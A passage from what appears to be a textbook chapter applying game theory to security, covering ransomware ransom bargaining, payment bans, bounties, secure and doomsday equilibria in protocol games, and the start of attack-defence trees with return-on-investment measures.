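The deal leaves each side 49 better off than a refusal would, but the company is still 51 worse off than if there had been no attack. Backups help even a company that ends up paying. If backups meant the company would lose only 20 by refusing, the ransom would fall to 11.

The equal split is only a benchmark. An attacker who could make a single final offer would demand almost 100, and a company that could do the same would offer little more than 2. In *Ransomware Negotiation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the two sides take turns making offers while the victim's losses grow. Paying can't reverse past losses, so the most the victim will pay falls over time. If the company in the example loses 20 of the 100 before a deal, splitting the remaining gain equally gives (39, −61), which is worse for both sides than an immediate deal.

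Zhang and colleagues design an automated procedure that settles the ransom quickly without revealing either side's limits to the other. This would help a company already under attack, but it could also make ransomware more profitable and so lead to more attacks.

### Why an attacker benefits from seeming irrational

Selten (1976), in *A simple game model of kidnapping*, analysed how a kidnapper and a hostage's family might settle on a ransom. Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright (2019), in *To pay or not*, adapted the game to ransomware. It has six steps:

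1. The attacker decides whether to infect the victim's computer.
2. If it does, it demands a ransom $D$.
3. The victim offers an amount $C$ between 0 and $D$.
4. An offer below $D$ may provoke the attacker into destroying the files. The probability is $a(1-C/D)$, where $a$ is between 0 and 1.
5. If the files survive, the attacker chooses between returning them for $C$ and destroying them.
6. The police catch the attacker with probability $q$.

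We can find the ransom by asking when the victim would rather pay in full than offer slightly less. Let $W$ be the victim's loss if the files are destroyed, and leave out the police for now. Offering one unit less than $D$ saves the victim 1 but raises the probability of destruction by $a/D$. Destruction costs the victim $W$ but saves the ransom, so the extra risk costs $a(W-D)/D$. The victim pays in full if this is at least 1, which means

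$$D\le\frac{a}{1+a}W.$$

In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, the attacker demands this maximum, and the victim pays and gets the files back. With $W=100$ and $a=1/2$, the ransom is about 33. If the police might catch the attacker and return the ransom, the attacker can demand more. The attacker doesn't attack if the expected ransom is too small to cover the expected punishment and the cost of returning the files.

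If $a=0$, the attacker can't get a ransom, because the victim knows it would accept any offer better than nothing. The attacker therefore benefits from a risk of acting irrationally, much as Schelling's brinkmanship relies on a risk that neither side fully controls.

The formula limits the ransom to half the victim's loss, even when $a$ is close to 1, because an offer slightly below the demand still carries only a small risk. Cartwright and colleagues suggest that an attacker who refuses all counter-offers could get close to the full loss, and they treat this refusal as a high value of $a$. But strict refusal is a different rule, under which any offer below the demand leads to certain destruction. If the victim believed the attacker would follow that rule, the attacker could demand almost 100.

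The attacker must also persuade the victim that payment will work. If there is a 10% chance that the files will be unusable after payment, the ransom falls by 10%. Being able to take the money without returning the files doesn't help the attacker, because if cheating were the better choice, victims would expect it and refuse to pay, and attacking would be pointless. Zhang and colleagues reach the same result for an attacker with no reputation to protect: the victim refuses to pay and the attacker deletes the data. An attacker who plans to extort many victims therefore has a reason to build a record of returning files.

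Deals can also fail because the attacker doesn't know how much a victim's files are worth. Suppose 30% of victims would lose 100 and the rest would lose 20. With $a=1/2$, the attacker can demand about 7, which everyone will pay, or about 33, which only the first group will pay. The higher demand brings in 10 per victim on average, so the attacker chooses it. The other 70% refuse and lose their files, although both sides would have preferred a deal at the lower price.

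### Backups and the ransom

Victims can prepare before any negotiation starts. Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *On the Economics of Ransomware*, study organisations that choose how much to spend on backups. At the same time, an attacker chooses how much effort to put into attacks and what ransom to demand. Each compromised organisation then decides whether to pay.

An organisation pays if the ransom is no greater than the value of the data it would otherwise lose. If all organisations backed up their data more often, they would have less to lose and the attacker would have to demand less. But each organisation treats the ransom as fixed, so if it expects to pay, it backs up its data only as often as it would to guard against ordinary hardware failures.

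Laszka and colleagues compare this equilibrium with the best plan that 100 identical organisations could agree on. When a unit of backup effort costs less than 0.5, the organisations back up so much that the attacker stays away. Between 0.5 and 1, they could still deter the attacker by coordinating, but in equilibrium they spend too little and the attacks go ahead. Above 1, deterrence is too expensive even for a coordinated group, though the group could still reduce its losses by investing more. For parameter values where the game has no equilibrium, Laszka and colleagues plot the average of two nearby pairs of strategies.

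Cartwright and colleagues also consider spending that makes attacks more likely to fail, such as antivirus software. Suppose the attacker gains 49 from a successful attack and loses 1 from a failed one. If an attack fails with probability $s$, the attacker expects $49(1-s)-s=49-50s$, so protection deters it only if $s$ is at least 98%. Protection must be almost perfect to deter an attacker who loses no more than a wasted email when an attack fails. Weaker protection can still be worth buying because fewer attacks succeed.

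### Extortion over stolen data

Attackers responded to better backups by stealing data as well as encrypting it, and threatening to publish it. Victims often can't tell whether any data was stolen. In *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023), an attacker tries to steal data and learns whether it succeeded. It then chooses a ransom and decides whether to present evidence of theft, such as a list of files. The victim sees the demand and any evidence, then decides whether to pay.

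Meurs and colleagues find five kinds of equilibrium. In some, only an attacker that has the data presents evidence. In the one they consider most likely in practice, the attacker claims a theft whether or not it happened, and the victim pays. They set the cost of recovering without a key at 20, the harm from publication at 10, the legal and other costs of paying at 10, and the probability of theft at 0.6. The victim will then pay up to $20+0.6\times10-10=16$. A victim who knew whether the attacker had the data would pay up to 20 if it did and 10 if it did not.

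Making false evidence more expensive can help the attacker. In another of their examples, raising its cost from 2.5 to 7.5 increases the attacker's average payoff from about 4 to about 5, because an attacker without the data stops paying for false evidence while the average ransom stays at 5.6.

Real evidence can also work against the attacker. Meurs and colleagues describe a victim who looked at the list of stolen files, decided they were unimportant and refused to pay. Another victim had working backups but paid because the list included customers' data. In *Double-sided Information Asymmetry in Double Extortion Ransomware*, Meurs, Cartwright and Cartwright also model the attacker's uncertainty about what the stolen files are worth. This uncertainty lowers the attacker's expected payoff.

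A victim can test a decryption key but can't check that an attacker has deleted every copy of its data. Coveware, which advises extortion victims, gives the example of LockBit in *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). LockBit, a ransomware group, promised to delete stolen data after payment, but when police took down its systems in February 2024, they found it had kept the data. SC Media's *Cyber extortion success rate declining* reports Coveware's earlier conclusion that paying to suppress stolen data has "de minimis to zero utility".

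Deals over encrypted files are more reliable. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) examined 119 victims who had paid. Three never received a key, and eight received one that at first worked only partly or not at all. At least nine faced another demand after paying. These numbers are probably too low, because victims may not have reported everything that happened afterwards.

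An attacker whose promises are unreliable can charge less. Suppose that in the first example paying would prevent only half the loss of 100. The company would then pay at most 50, and an equal split of the surplus would set the ransom at 26. The payoffs would be (24, −76), which is worse for both sides than a deal they could trust.

### Why payments lead to more attacks

A victim decides whether to pay after the attack has happened, but the attacker decides whether to attack on the basis of what it expects victims to do. Suppose an attack costs 5 and has a 50% chance of locking the victim's files, and each payment leaves the attacker with 49. If a fraction $p$ of victims pay, the attacker's average profit is

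$$\frac12\times49p-5.$$

This is positive when $p$ is greater than about 20%. Each victim who pays makes future attacks more attractive, but others bear most of the cost. Paying saves the victim 49, while every further victim who pays loses 51. If a payment leads to more than about 0.96 (49/51) additional successful attacks, victims as a group would be better off if the first one refused. Laszka and colleagues cite evidence that concessions to terrorist kidnappers have led to substantially more kidnappings, and they expect a similar effect for ransomware.

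Most victims now refuse to pay. In the 2025 study, Meurs and colleagues analysed 481 attacks on organisations between 2019 and the start of 2023, using records from the Dutch police and an incident-response company. About 25% of the victims paid, and those with fully recoverable backups were much less likely to pay. Coveware put the share who paid in the third quarter of 2025 at 23%, according to TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?* Among victims who faced only data theft, 19% paid. By the second quarter of 2026, the rate for data theft alone had fallen to 15%, and Coveware reported a new low in the overall rate but did not give the number. Coveware's figures cover its own clients, so they may not represent all victims.

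Lower payment rates don't necessarily make extortion less profitable. The average payment among Coveware's clients was $376,941 in the third quarter of 2025 and $1,880,612 in the second quarter of 2026. With payments five times as large, average revenue per victim would have fallen only if the overall payment rate had dropped from 23% to below 5%. Much of the increase came from a few very large payments, including some by law firms whose confidential files a group had stolen. The median payment in the second quarter of 2026 was only $150,000. Attackers can make up for many refusals by finding a few victims with a great deal to lose.

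### Should governments ban ransom payments?

A ban on ransom payments could solve a problem that no victim can solve alone. Attackers who wanted only money would have no reason to attack an organisation they knew could not pay.

On 3 December 2026 the British government said it would go ahead with such a ban for hospitals, schools, councils and operators of critical infrastructure. According to Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, the government still has to put the ban into law through a forthcoming National Security Bill. Other organisations may still pay but will have to disclose payments afterwards. The government has dropped an earlier plan to make victims obtain a licence before paying. Medium and large organisations will have to report attacks within 72 hours. Meurs and colleagues noted in 2023 that the US state of North Carolina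 already prohibited public bodies from paying, though they could not establish the penalty. The Cabinet Office (2026), in *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware cyber attacks*, nevertheless calls the British ban the first of its kind.

The most serious objection is that a ban hurts any organisation that attackers still target. In the first example, it would raise the victim's loss from 51 to 100, so organisations under the ban would benefit only if successful attacks on them fell by more than 49%. For a hospital, the additional loss may include harm to patients, and Laszka and colleagues call this a moral dilemma.

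Whether attacks would fall that far depends partly on how attackers choose their targets. A group that studies each victim before demanding millions can easily check whether a ban applies, but one that sends the same email to thousands of addresses has less reason to check. A ban also does little to stop attackers who want to cause disruption or can sell the stolen data.

Attackers may also move to organisations that are still allowed to pay. In Laszka and colleagues' model of two groups, when one group becomes a more attractive target, the attacker concentrates on it and attacks the other less. A ban on payments by public bodies might protect hospitals but increase attacks on private companies. A ban that covered everyone would avoid this problem within the country, but it would also apply to companies that could not survive without their data.

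A ban on ransom payments must also be credible. If attackers expect the government to make an exception when lives are at risk, they have a reason to attack hospitals and make the crisis as severe as possible. Victims may also pay in secret, which would deprive the police of information.

A penalty for paying is a milder alternative. Suppose the company in the first example must pay a fine of 40 on top of any ransom. It will then pay a ransom of at most 60, and an equal split of the remaining surplus sets the ransom at 31. The attacker's payoff falls from 49 to 29 and the company's total loss rises from 51 to 71, so each side bears half the fine. But in the signalling game of Meurs and colleagues, the attacker bears all of it, because it demands the most the victim will pay and must lower that demand by the full amount of the fine. Such a penalty therefore hurts victims less when attackers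 have more bargaining power.

The case for a ban is therefore strongest for organisations that attackers select deliberately and that can keep working without their data. Better backups would make a ban less harmful to victims and reduce the incentive to attack. No evidence yet shows how the British ban will work in practice.

### Bounties and returned cryptocurrency

A bug bounty is a reward that a company pays to people who report security flaws in its software. Suppose a researcher has found a flaw that will cost the company 40 on average if nobody reports it. Reporting it takes time that the researcher values at 5, and fixing it costs the company 5. With no report, the researcher gets 0 and the company gets −40. With a report, their payoffs add up to −10 whatever the bounty, which is a joint gain of 30. A bounty of 20 splits this gain equally, leaving the researcher with 15 and the company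 with −25.

Unlike a ransom, this payment leaves the company better off than if the researcher had never contacted it. The researcher did not create the danger, so the disagreement outcome is the same as no contact. But if the researcher could sell the flaw to criminals for 30, costing the company 100, and threatened to do so, the disagreement outcome would become (30, −100). The bounty would rise to 65, for a result of (60, −70). The researcher would then be extorting the company, even if both still called the payment a bounty.

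Victims of cryptocurrency theft sometimes offer the thief a "bounty" for returning most of the money. Suppose a thief takes coins worth 100 but expects to keep only 40 after paying to launder them and allowing for the risk of arrest. Without a deal, the thief gains 40 and the victim loses 100. If the thief instead keeps 70 as a reward and returns 30, both are 30 better off than without a deal. Better tracing of the coins would help the victim even if the police never caught the thief. If the thief expected to keep only 10, splitting the gain from a deal equally would reduce the reward to 55. Compared with no theft, however, the thief gains what the victim loses, so the reward encourages theft just as a ransom encourages extortion.

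### Choosing threats before bargaining

So far the disagreement outcome has been fixed. In 1953 Nash extended his solution to games in which the players' threats determine it. Each player first commits to a threat, which is what they will do if the talks fail. The players then bargain, and the disagreement outcome is the result of carrying out both threats.

If the players can transfer money and are neutral about risk, they share the surplus equally. Let $S$ be the highest total payoff they can achieve together, and let $t_A$ and $t_D$ be their payoffs if they carry out their threats. The settlement is

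$$\left(\frac{S+t_A-t_D}{2},\ \frac{S-t_A+t_D}{2}\right).$$

The attacker therefore wants to maximize $t_A-t_D$ and the defender wants to minimize it, so choosing threats is a zero-sum game. A player may choose a threat that would hurt itself, as long as it would hurt the other player more.

Kalai and Kalai calculate this settlement by splitting the payoffs into common and opposed parts, and call it the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. To apply this value to the ransom, suppose the attacker can also publish the data, which costs it 4 and raises the company's loss to 130. The company can hire investigators for 6, and their work costs the attacker 20. The table gives the payoffs before any ransom.

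| | Company does not investigate | Company investigates |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker returns the data** | (−2, 0) | (−22, −6) |
| **Attacker deletes the data** | (0, −100) | (−20, −106) |
| **Attacker publishes the data** | (−4, −130) | (−24, −136) |

The highest total is −2, when the attacker returns the data and the company does not investigate. For the threats, we compare the differences between the two payoffs. Publishing gives the attacker the largest difference whatever the company does, and investigating then reduces it from 126 to 112. The coco value is therefore

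$$\left(\frac{-2+112}{2},\ \frac{-2-112}{2}\right)=(55,-57).$$

The company pays a ransom of 57, the attacker returns the data, and neither carries out its threat. If the company could not threaten to investigate, it would have to pay 64.

Neither threat would be credible unless the side making it had committed to it or had a reputation to protect. If the talks failed, the attacker would save 4 by deleting the data instead of publishing it, and the company would save 6 by not hiring investigators. If neither side believed the other's threat, the ransom would return to 51.

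## Equilibria when both sides' goals can succeed or fail together

The players in the ransom examples had money at stake and were rarely indifferent between outcomes. In a binary game, each player can only succeed or fail, so indifference is common. This doesn't matter when exactly one side wins, because two outcomes that are equally good for the defender are also equally good for the attacker. But when both sides can succeed (1, 1) or both can fail (0, 0), a defender whose own result is the same either way may decide whether the attacker succeeds.

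### A defender who doesn't care

In the burglary example, the attacker wants the contents of a safe. The defender wants an undamaged office and payment for anything it hands over. Suppose the drill can't get through the safe's lock. The attacker can offer to buy the contents, or can break in and wreck the office without opening the safe.

| Attacker | Defender | Payoffs (attacker, defender) |
|---|---|---|
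| Offers to buy | Sells | (1, 1) |
| Offers to buy | Refuses | (0, 1) |
| Breaks in | No decision to make | (0, 0) |

Backward induction starts with the defender's decision but doesn't determine it, because the defender's payoff is 1 either way. The outcome depends on how the players break ties.

| Tie-breaking | Result | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| The defender is friendly | The attacker makes an offer and the defender sells | (1, 1) |
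| The defender is hostile and the attacker is friendly | The attacker makes an offer and the defender refuses | (0, 1) |
| Both are hostile | The attacker breaks in | (0, 0) |

All three results are subgame-perfect equilibria. If the defender plans to refuse, the attacker fails whatever it does, so it has no reason of its own to spare the office.

### Secure equilibrium

In 2004, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jurdziński, in *Games with Secure Equilibria*, proposed a solution concept in which both players are hostile. Each player first tries to do as well as possible. Between outcomes that are equally good for itself, it prefers the one that is worse for its opponent. In a binary game, the attacker's ranking is

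$$(1,0)>(1,1)>(0,0)>(0,1),$$

and the defender's is

$$(0,1)>(1,1)>(0,0)>(1,0).$$

These rankings are the same as in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player most prefers to succeed alone, and both prefer joint success to joint failure.

A secure equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can reach an outcome it ranks higher by changing only its own strategy. Equivalently, it is a Nash equilibrium in which a player can't hurt the other without also hurting itself. If the defender switches from $\delta$ to $\delta'$ while the attacker keeps to $\alpha$, this means

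$$u_A(\alpha,\delta')<u_A(\alpha,\delta)\ \Rightarrow\ u_D(\alpha,\delta')<u_D(\alpha,\delta),$$

and the same must hold with the roles reversed. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore interpret a secure equilibrium as an enforceable contract.

The burglary game has the same structure as one of their examples, and its only secure outcome is (0, 0). The sale is not secure because the defender would lose nothing by refusing. An offer followed by a refusal is not secure either, because the attacker could wreck the office instead and be no worse off.

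If the players don't randomise, we can find the secure equilibria of a binary game by subtracting half the opponent's payoff from each player's own and then finding the ordinary Nash equilibria of the new game. The attacker's payoffs from (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 0) and (0, 1) become 1, 1/2, 0 and −1/2, which is the order secure equilibrium requires. No single fraction works for every game with numerical payoffs, because a player's own payoffs may differ by so little that subtracting even a small fraction of the opponent's payoff would outweigh the difference.

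### Why there is a single best secure outcome

Some games have no secure equilibrium. The game with two servers doesn't even have a Nash equilibrium when the attacker and the guard choose simultaneously without randomising. Others have several secure equilibria. In one example from Chatterjee and colleagues, two players get (2, 1) if both choose their first option, (1, 2) if both choose their second, and (0, 0) otherwise. Both matching outcomes are secure equilibria, but each player prefers a different one.

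A stronger result holds for graph games, where two players take turns moving a token between positions and see every move. Play continues forever, and a player's goal is a set of infinite paths, such as all the paths that never visit an unsafe position. A finite game tree also fits this description if the token stays at its final position forever. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that every binary game of this kind has exactly one maximal secure payoff pair, meaning a secure pair that both players like at least as much as any other secure pair. The theorem covers all goals that are Borel sets, a very broad class that includes the goals engineers use to verify software.

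The proof relies on a theorem by Donald Martin. If one player pursues such a goal and the other only tries to prevent it, one of them has a strategy that is certain to work. Let $\varphi_A$ and $\varphi_D$ be the two players' goals, and apply Martin's theorem to the goal "the attacker succeeds and the defender fails". Either the attacker can force this result, or the defender can force its opposite, which is

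$$\lnot(\varphi_A\land\lnot\varphi_D)\quad\text{or equivalently}\quad \varphi_A\rightarrow\varphi_D.$$

In words, if the attacker succeeds, so does the defender. Chatterjee and colleagues call this a retaliating strategy, because an attacker who makes the defender fail will fail too. The same argument applies with the roles reversed, so there are four kinds of position:

| Position | Maximal secure payoffs |
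|---|---|
| The attacker can force its own success and the defender's failure | (1, 0) |
| The defender can force its own success and the attacker's failure | (0, 1) |
| Both can retaliate, and some pair of retaliating strategies makes both succeed | (1, 1) |
| Both can retaliate, but no such pair makes both succeed | (0, 0) |

When both players use retaliating strategies, neither can succeed alone, so the result must be (1, 1) or (0, 0). If it is (1, 1), the pair is secure because both players have succeeded and neither can make the other fail without failing as well.

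In the last kind of position, neither player can force its own success. If the defender could, the attacker could answer with a retaliating strategy and both would succeed, contrary to the assumption. Martin's theorem then implies that each player can block the other. If both do so, neither can succeed or make the other worse off by changing strategy.

The word "maximal" matters because (0, 0) may be secure in a position where (1, 1) is secure too. In another of their examples, each player has to visit its own target repeatedly and needs the other's help to get there. If both always refuse to help, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. But both succeed if each helps only when the other has helped since the last round. The players must remember the last round to follow this rule, and no strategy without memory can replace it.

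The maximal secure outcome may not be unique in games with more than two players. Chatterjee and colleagues show that a three-player game can have several, even if each player only wants to reach a target. *Secure Equilibria in Weighted Games* (2014) extends the two-player analysis to numerical payoffs by studying two zero-sum games, one for each player's ranking of outcomes.

A secure equilibrium doesn't have to be subgame-perfect, so it may rely on an empty threat. *Existence of Secure Equilibrium in Multi-Player Games with Perfect Information* (2014) reports that Brihaye and colleagues combined the two requirements and proved that equilibria meeting both exist in two-player games where payoffs depend on how many moves each player takes to reach its target.

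### Selling a house without trust

*Doomsday Equilibria for Omega-Regular Games* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2013) defines a related concept for any number of players. In a doomsday equilibrium, everyone succeeds if they all follow their strategies, but if any group of players deviates and makes even one other player fail, then everyone fails. With two players, the doomsday equilibria are exactly the secure equilibria with payoffs (1, 1).

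The main example is the sale of a house. The seller decides whether to transfer the house, and then the buyer decides whether to pay. The seller's goal is to receive the money, and the buyer's is to receive the house. Either could cheat the other, so there is no fixed attacker, and the table lists the seller's payoff first.

| Seller | Buyer | Payoffs (seller, buyer) |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers the house | Pays | (1, 1) |
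| Transfers the house | Does not pay | (0, 1) |
| Keeps the house | Pays | (1, 0) |
| Keeps the house | Does not pay | (0, 0) |

The buyer succeeds once it has the house, whether or not it pays, and it would rather keep the money. The seller foresees this and keeps the house. The only secure equilibrium is therefore (0, 0), although both would prefer the sale.

Now suppose the seller can confirm or cancel the exchange in a final move. Cancelling returns the house and any money, so both fail. In practice, this would require a trusted third party, such as an escrow agent. The seller can now safely transfer the house, because it can cancel if the buyer doesn't pay. The buyer can safely pay, because it has already seen the transfer and the seller can't keep both the house and the money. If the seller transfers the house, the buyer pays, and the seller confirms, the result is (1, 1). Any deviation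 that makes one of them fail makes both fail, so this is a doomsday equilibrium.

The threat to cancel is more credible than the nuclear threats in the deterrence games, because the seller loses nothing by retaliating. A seller who hasn't been paid has already failed, and a hostile seller prefers (0, 0) to (0, 1). Hostility therefore protects this deal, although it destroyed the one over the safe.

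### Finding doomsday equilibria

Chatterjee and colleagues' algorithm to search for these equilibria first computes a retaliation region for each player, which is the set of positions from which that player, acting alone, can guarantee that either it succeeds or everyone fails. The algorithm then looks for a path that stays within every player's region and on which all players succeed. If there is one, the players follow it until one of them deviates, and then the others retaliate.

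In the house sale, the whole path to (1, 1) lies in the buyer's region, with or without the final move. The seller's region is different:

| Position | Without "cancel" | With "cancel" |
|---|---|---|
| Before the transfer | Inside: the seller can keep the house | Inside |
| After the transfer, before payment | **Outside: the buyer can succeed without paying** | Inside: the seller can cancel |
| After payment | Inside: the seller has the money | Inside: the seller can confirm |

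Without the final move, the path to (1, 1) has to pass through a position where the seller has no protection, so there is no doomsday equilibrium.

This method works for goals that depend only on what happens in the long run, but it needs extra steps for goals that a player can permanently reach or lose. The next table shows how hard it is to decide whether a doomsday equilibrium exists. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the game. PSPACE problems need only polynomial memory but may take much longer than polynomial time, and EXPTIME problems may take exponential time. A "complete" problem is among the hardest in its class.

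| Each player's goal | Players see everything | Players see only part of the game |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | Polynomial time (complete) | EXPTIME-complete |
| Visit a target infinitely often | Polynomial time (complete) | EXPTIME-complete |
| Eventually stay in a target area | Polynomial time (complete) | EXPTIME-complete |
| Never leave a safe area | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Parity goal | In PSPACE, NP-hard and coNP-hard | EXPTIME-complete |

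A parity goal gives each position a number and requires the smallest number that recurs forever to be even. Many complicated goals reduce to this form. Retaliation is hard to plan when each player's goal is to stay safe, because a player who has left its own safe area must force every other player out of theirs at some point, and visiting one unsafe position may cut off the route to another.

The results in the last column are useful because real participants in a protocol have private information. Chatterjee and colleagues report that the basic questions about Nash and secure equilibria are undecidable in games with many players and imperfect information, so no algorithm can answer them in every case.

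In one of their examples, a doomsday equilibrium survives partial information. Three players repeatedly need information from one another, and none can tell which of the other two sent it. They agree that players 1 and 2 will send and player 3 will not. If player 2 stops sending, player 1 receives nothing and stops too, so everyone fails. If player 3 secretly sends in player 2's place, player 1 doesn't notice, but it still gets what it needs and can retaliate later.

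### Coalitions that will not sacrifice a member

Doomsday equilibrium is a demanding standard, because retaliation must make everyone fail. Brice (2025), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, studies a weaker requirement called strong secure equilibrium. No coalition may be able to harm an outsider without harming at least one of its own members. If $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff before a deviation and $u_i'$ its payoff afterwards, the definition rules out any coalition $C$ for which

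$$u_i'\ge u_i\ \text{for every } i\in C,\qquad u_j'<u_j\ \text{for some } j\notin C.$$

Every doomsday equilibrium satisfies this condition, but the reverse is not true. *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* (Brice, Raskin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Alice, Bob and Charlie exchange an endless series of items without a trusted third party. Each pair uses the third person as an intermediary. Alice could cheat Bob with Charlie's help by taking an item and sending nothing back. Bob would then stop trading with both of them. Alice would gain an item, but Charlie would only lose a trading partner, so Charlie has no reason to help.

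This deters the attack, because Alice needs an accomplice and the accomplice would lose. It is not a doomsday equilibrium, because Alice succeeds. Like a defender's reputation, the deterrent fails if everyone knows which exchange is last.

Brice and colleagues prove that a protocol is safe if and only if every permitted way of following it is a strong secure equilibrium in which nobody is wronged. The designer specifies what counts as being wronged for each participant, such as sending an item and never receiving one. An attack is a deviation by an alliance that wrongs an outsider without wronging any of the alliance's own members. Binary payoffs are enough for this result because each participant is either wronged or not.

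They apply the idea to the Zhou–Gollmann protocol, in which Alice sends Bob a message and each needs proof that the other took part. Alice first sends the message encrypted, and Bob returns a signed receipt. She then sends the key, and Bob returns a second receipt. If the second receipt doesn't arrive, Alice can deposit the key with a trusted third party before a deadline. The third party publishes the key with a confirmation that serves as proof for both sides. Alice counts as wronged if Bob obtains his proof and she never obtains hers, and vice versa.

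The model by Brice and colleagues can also represent participants with different motives. A completely hostile participant is a player who always succeeds and so has nothing to lose. A fully trusted participant is a player who is wronged whenever anyone else is, and so never joins an attack. The communication network is another player, which may delay messages to help any attacker but must eventually deliver them.

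Brice decides whether a suitable equilibrium exists by turning the question into a two-player win-or-lose game. One player, Prover, proposes each move of the original game. The other, Challenger, accepts or replaces it, and each player whose move Challenger replaces goes on a list. Once Challenger has replaced a move, it wins if at least one player ends up worse off than planned but no player on the list does. If it has replaced none, it wins only if Prover's plan fails to produce the required result.

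Names are never removed from the list, so an algorithm can solve the game one stage at a time without storing the whole game. The problem is PSPACE-complete for parity goals. It is EXPTIME-complete when each player's goal is defined by its own automaton, a machine that reads the play and determines whether the player has succeeded. Both cases take polynomial time if the number of players and the number of different labels in their goals are fixed.

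### Protocols whose users have unknown incentives

These concepts all fix the players' preferences in advance, whereas Melissen starts from the protocol's objective, such as a fair exchange of signed contracts. A protocol passes the classical test if the participants who support the objective have a strategy that achieves it whatever the others do. Melissen argues that this test can be too strong, because a protocol can fail it even when no rational attacker would choose to defeat the objective. It can also be too weak, because a protocol can pass even when its supporters would have to act irrationally to achieve the objective.

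Melissen therefore calls a protocol correct if every rational outcome meets the objective. Nash equilibrium or any other solution concept can define which outcomes are rational. If the chosen concept gives no rational outcome, every possible outcome must meet the objective.

In a simple contract-signing protocol, Alice sends Bob a signed contract, and Bob then signs and returns his own. Each would most like to receive a signature without giving one. In the only Nash equilibrium, Alice never signs, so the protocol fails to produce an exchange of signatures. It succeeds under a more cooperative solution concept due to Joseph Halpern, in which Alice takes the risk of signing first.

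A designer who doesn't know the participants' preferences can't guarantee that a protocol is correct under Nash equilibrium for all possible preferences unless every outcome meets the objective. If some outcome fails the objective, the participants could all prefer that outcome to any other.

Melissen instead asks whose support is enough to defend an objective. A group supports an objective if each member prefers every outcome that meets it to every outcome that does not. The group can defend it if the protocol is correct whenever the group supports the objective, whatever the others want. A group that can defend an objective can still do so after gaining members, so the smallest such groups provide a measure of the protocol's security.

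An objective can fail even when every player supports it and nobody is hostile. Suppose two players get 100 each if both choose their first option, 1 each if both choose their second, and nothing otherwise. The objective is the outcome worth 100, which both of them want. But if each expects the other to choose the second option, each does best to choose it too, so the outcome worth 1 is also a Nash equilibrium.

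Melissen proves that everyone's support is enough under Nash equilibrium only if, for every bad outcome, some player can turn it into a good one by changing only their own strategy. A second condition rules out cases in which players keep switching between good outcomes without settling. *On Defendability of Security Properties* (Jamroga, Melissen and Schnoor, 2014) extends the analysis to games where different strategies can lead to the same outcome, which is common in protocols.

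The ASW contract-signing protocol shows how the measure works. Alice and Bob exchange commitments to sign and then exchange signatures. If one signature doesn't arrive, the person waiting for it can ask a third party for a replacement contract. With a reliable third party, Alice and Bob can each defend fairness towards themselves. If the third party may stop at any time, fairness requires the support of either Bob or the third party. Bob can support it by returning his signature as soon as he receives Alice's, but Alice can't secure it alone because she signs first and can't make him reply.

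### Should we assume that an indifferent opponent is hostile?

Secure, doomsday and strong secure equilibria all guard against opponents who will do harm when doing so doesn't hurt their own goals. This is prudent when checking a protocol that strangers will use, because a false alarm may lead the designer to add an unneeded step, while a missed attack may affect everyone who relies on the protocol. For similar reasons, Brice and colleagues let attackers see everything in their protocol checks, since an attacker without the information might still guess correctly.

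Assuming hostility can also account for self-interest that the binary goals leave out. In the house sale, the buyer's goal is to get the house, so the buyer in the model doesn't care about paying. Under a friendly tie-breaking rule, the buyer would pay and the sale would need no safeguards. But real buyers would rather keep their money, so the hostile rule gives the right answer even if they don't want to harm the seller.

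In the deal over the safe, the defender's goal leaves out one reason to cooperate, the profit from the sale, so the defender succeeds whether it sells or refuses. Suppose we use the payoffs from the earlier purchase and failed burglary, in thousands of dollars.

| Outcome | Binary payoffs | Payoffs in money |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker offers and defender sells | (1, 1) | (4, 2) |
| Attacker offers and defender refuses | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
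| Attacker breaks in and fails | (0, 0) | (−2, −4) |

The defender now prefers selling, and the attacker prefers buying to breaking in. The sale is the only result of backward induction and the only secure outcome. The binary model predicted a wrecked office because it left out a profit of 2. Even a profit of one cent would have changed the prediction, because a player in a secure equilibrium never gives up any of its own payoff to hurt the opponent.

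A prediction that depends on how a tie is broken is therefore fragile. The game is worth solving under both tie-breaking rules and, if the answers differ, the next step is to find out what the indifferent player would really gain or lose. A designer can sometimes remove the tie, for instance by paying a small commission on a completed sale. The right convention also depends on the model, since security games usually assume that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favor.

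Even the hostile rule is too mild for a saboteur who is willing to fail if the defender fails too, because a player in a secure equilibrium always puts its own success first. Brice's player who always succeeds covers this case. In a game with one attacker and one defender, it restores the zero-sum requirement that the defender must succeed whatever the attacker does. The house sale fails this requirement even with the "cancel" move, because a seller who only wants to stop the buyer from getting the house can always cancel.

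## Attack-defence trees with separate costs and gains

The binary model predicted a wrecked office in the burglary because it left out the defender's profit from a sale. A tree can include such amounts if every step has a cost and each side has its own gains and losses. Researchers were working on such trees before Kordy and colleagues linked attack-defence trees to win-or-lose games in 2010.

### Returns on defence and attack

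Bistarelli, Dall'Aglio and Peretti (2006), in *Strategic games on defense trees*, use an earlier kind of tree, in which countermeasures appear only beside the basic attack steps. They give the defender a return on investment (ROI) and the attacker a return on attack (ROA):

$$\text{ROI}=\frac{Lm-K}{K},\qquad \text{ROA}=\frac{G(1-m)-c}{c}.$$

Here $L$ is the yearly loss the defender expects from an attack without protection, $m$ is the share of that loss a countermeasure prevents, and $K$ is the countermeasure's cost. The attacker gains $G$ from a success and spends $c$, which includes any extra cost the countermeasure causes. Each return is the net gain per euro spent.

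In their example, a thief wants a company's server, worth €100,000, and can either break down the door or use the keys. The company expects to lose €9,000 a year from forced entry and €9,300 from entry with keys. A security door costs €1,500 and removes 70% of the risk of forced entry, but does nothing against keys. A better lock costs €300 and removes 20% of the risk from keys, but does nothing against force. The thief values the server at €30,000 and would spend €6,000 on forcing the security door. For that attack and that defence,

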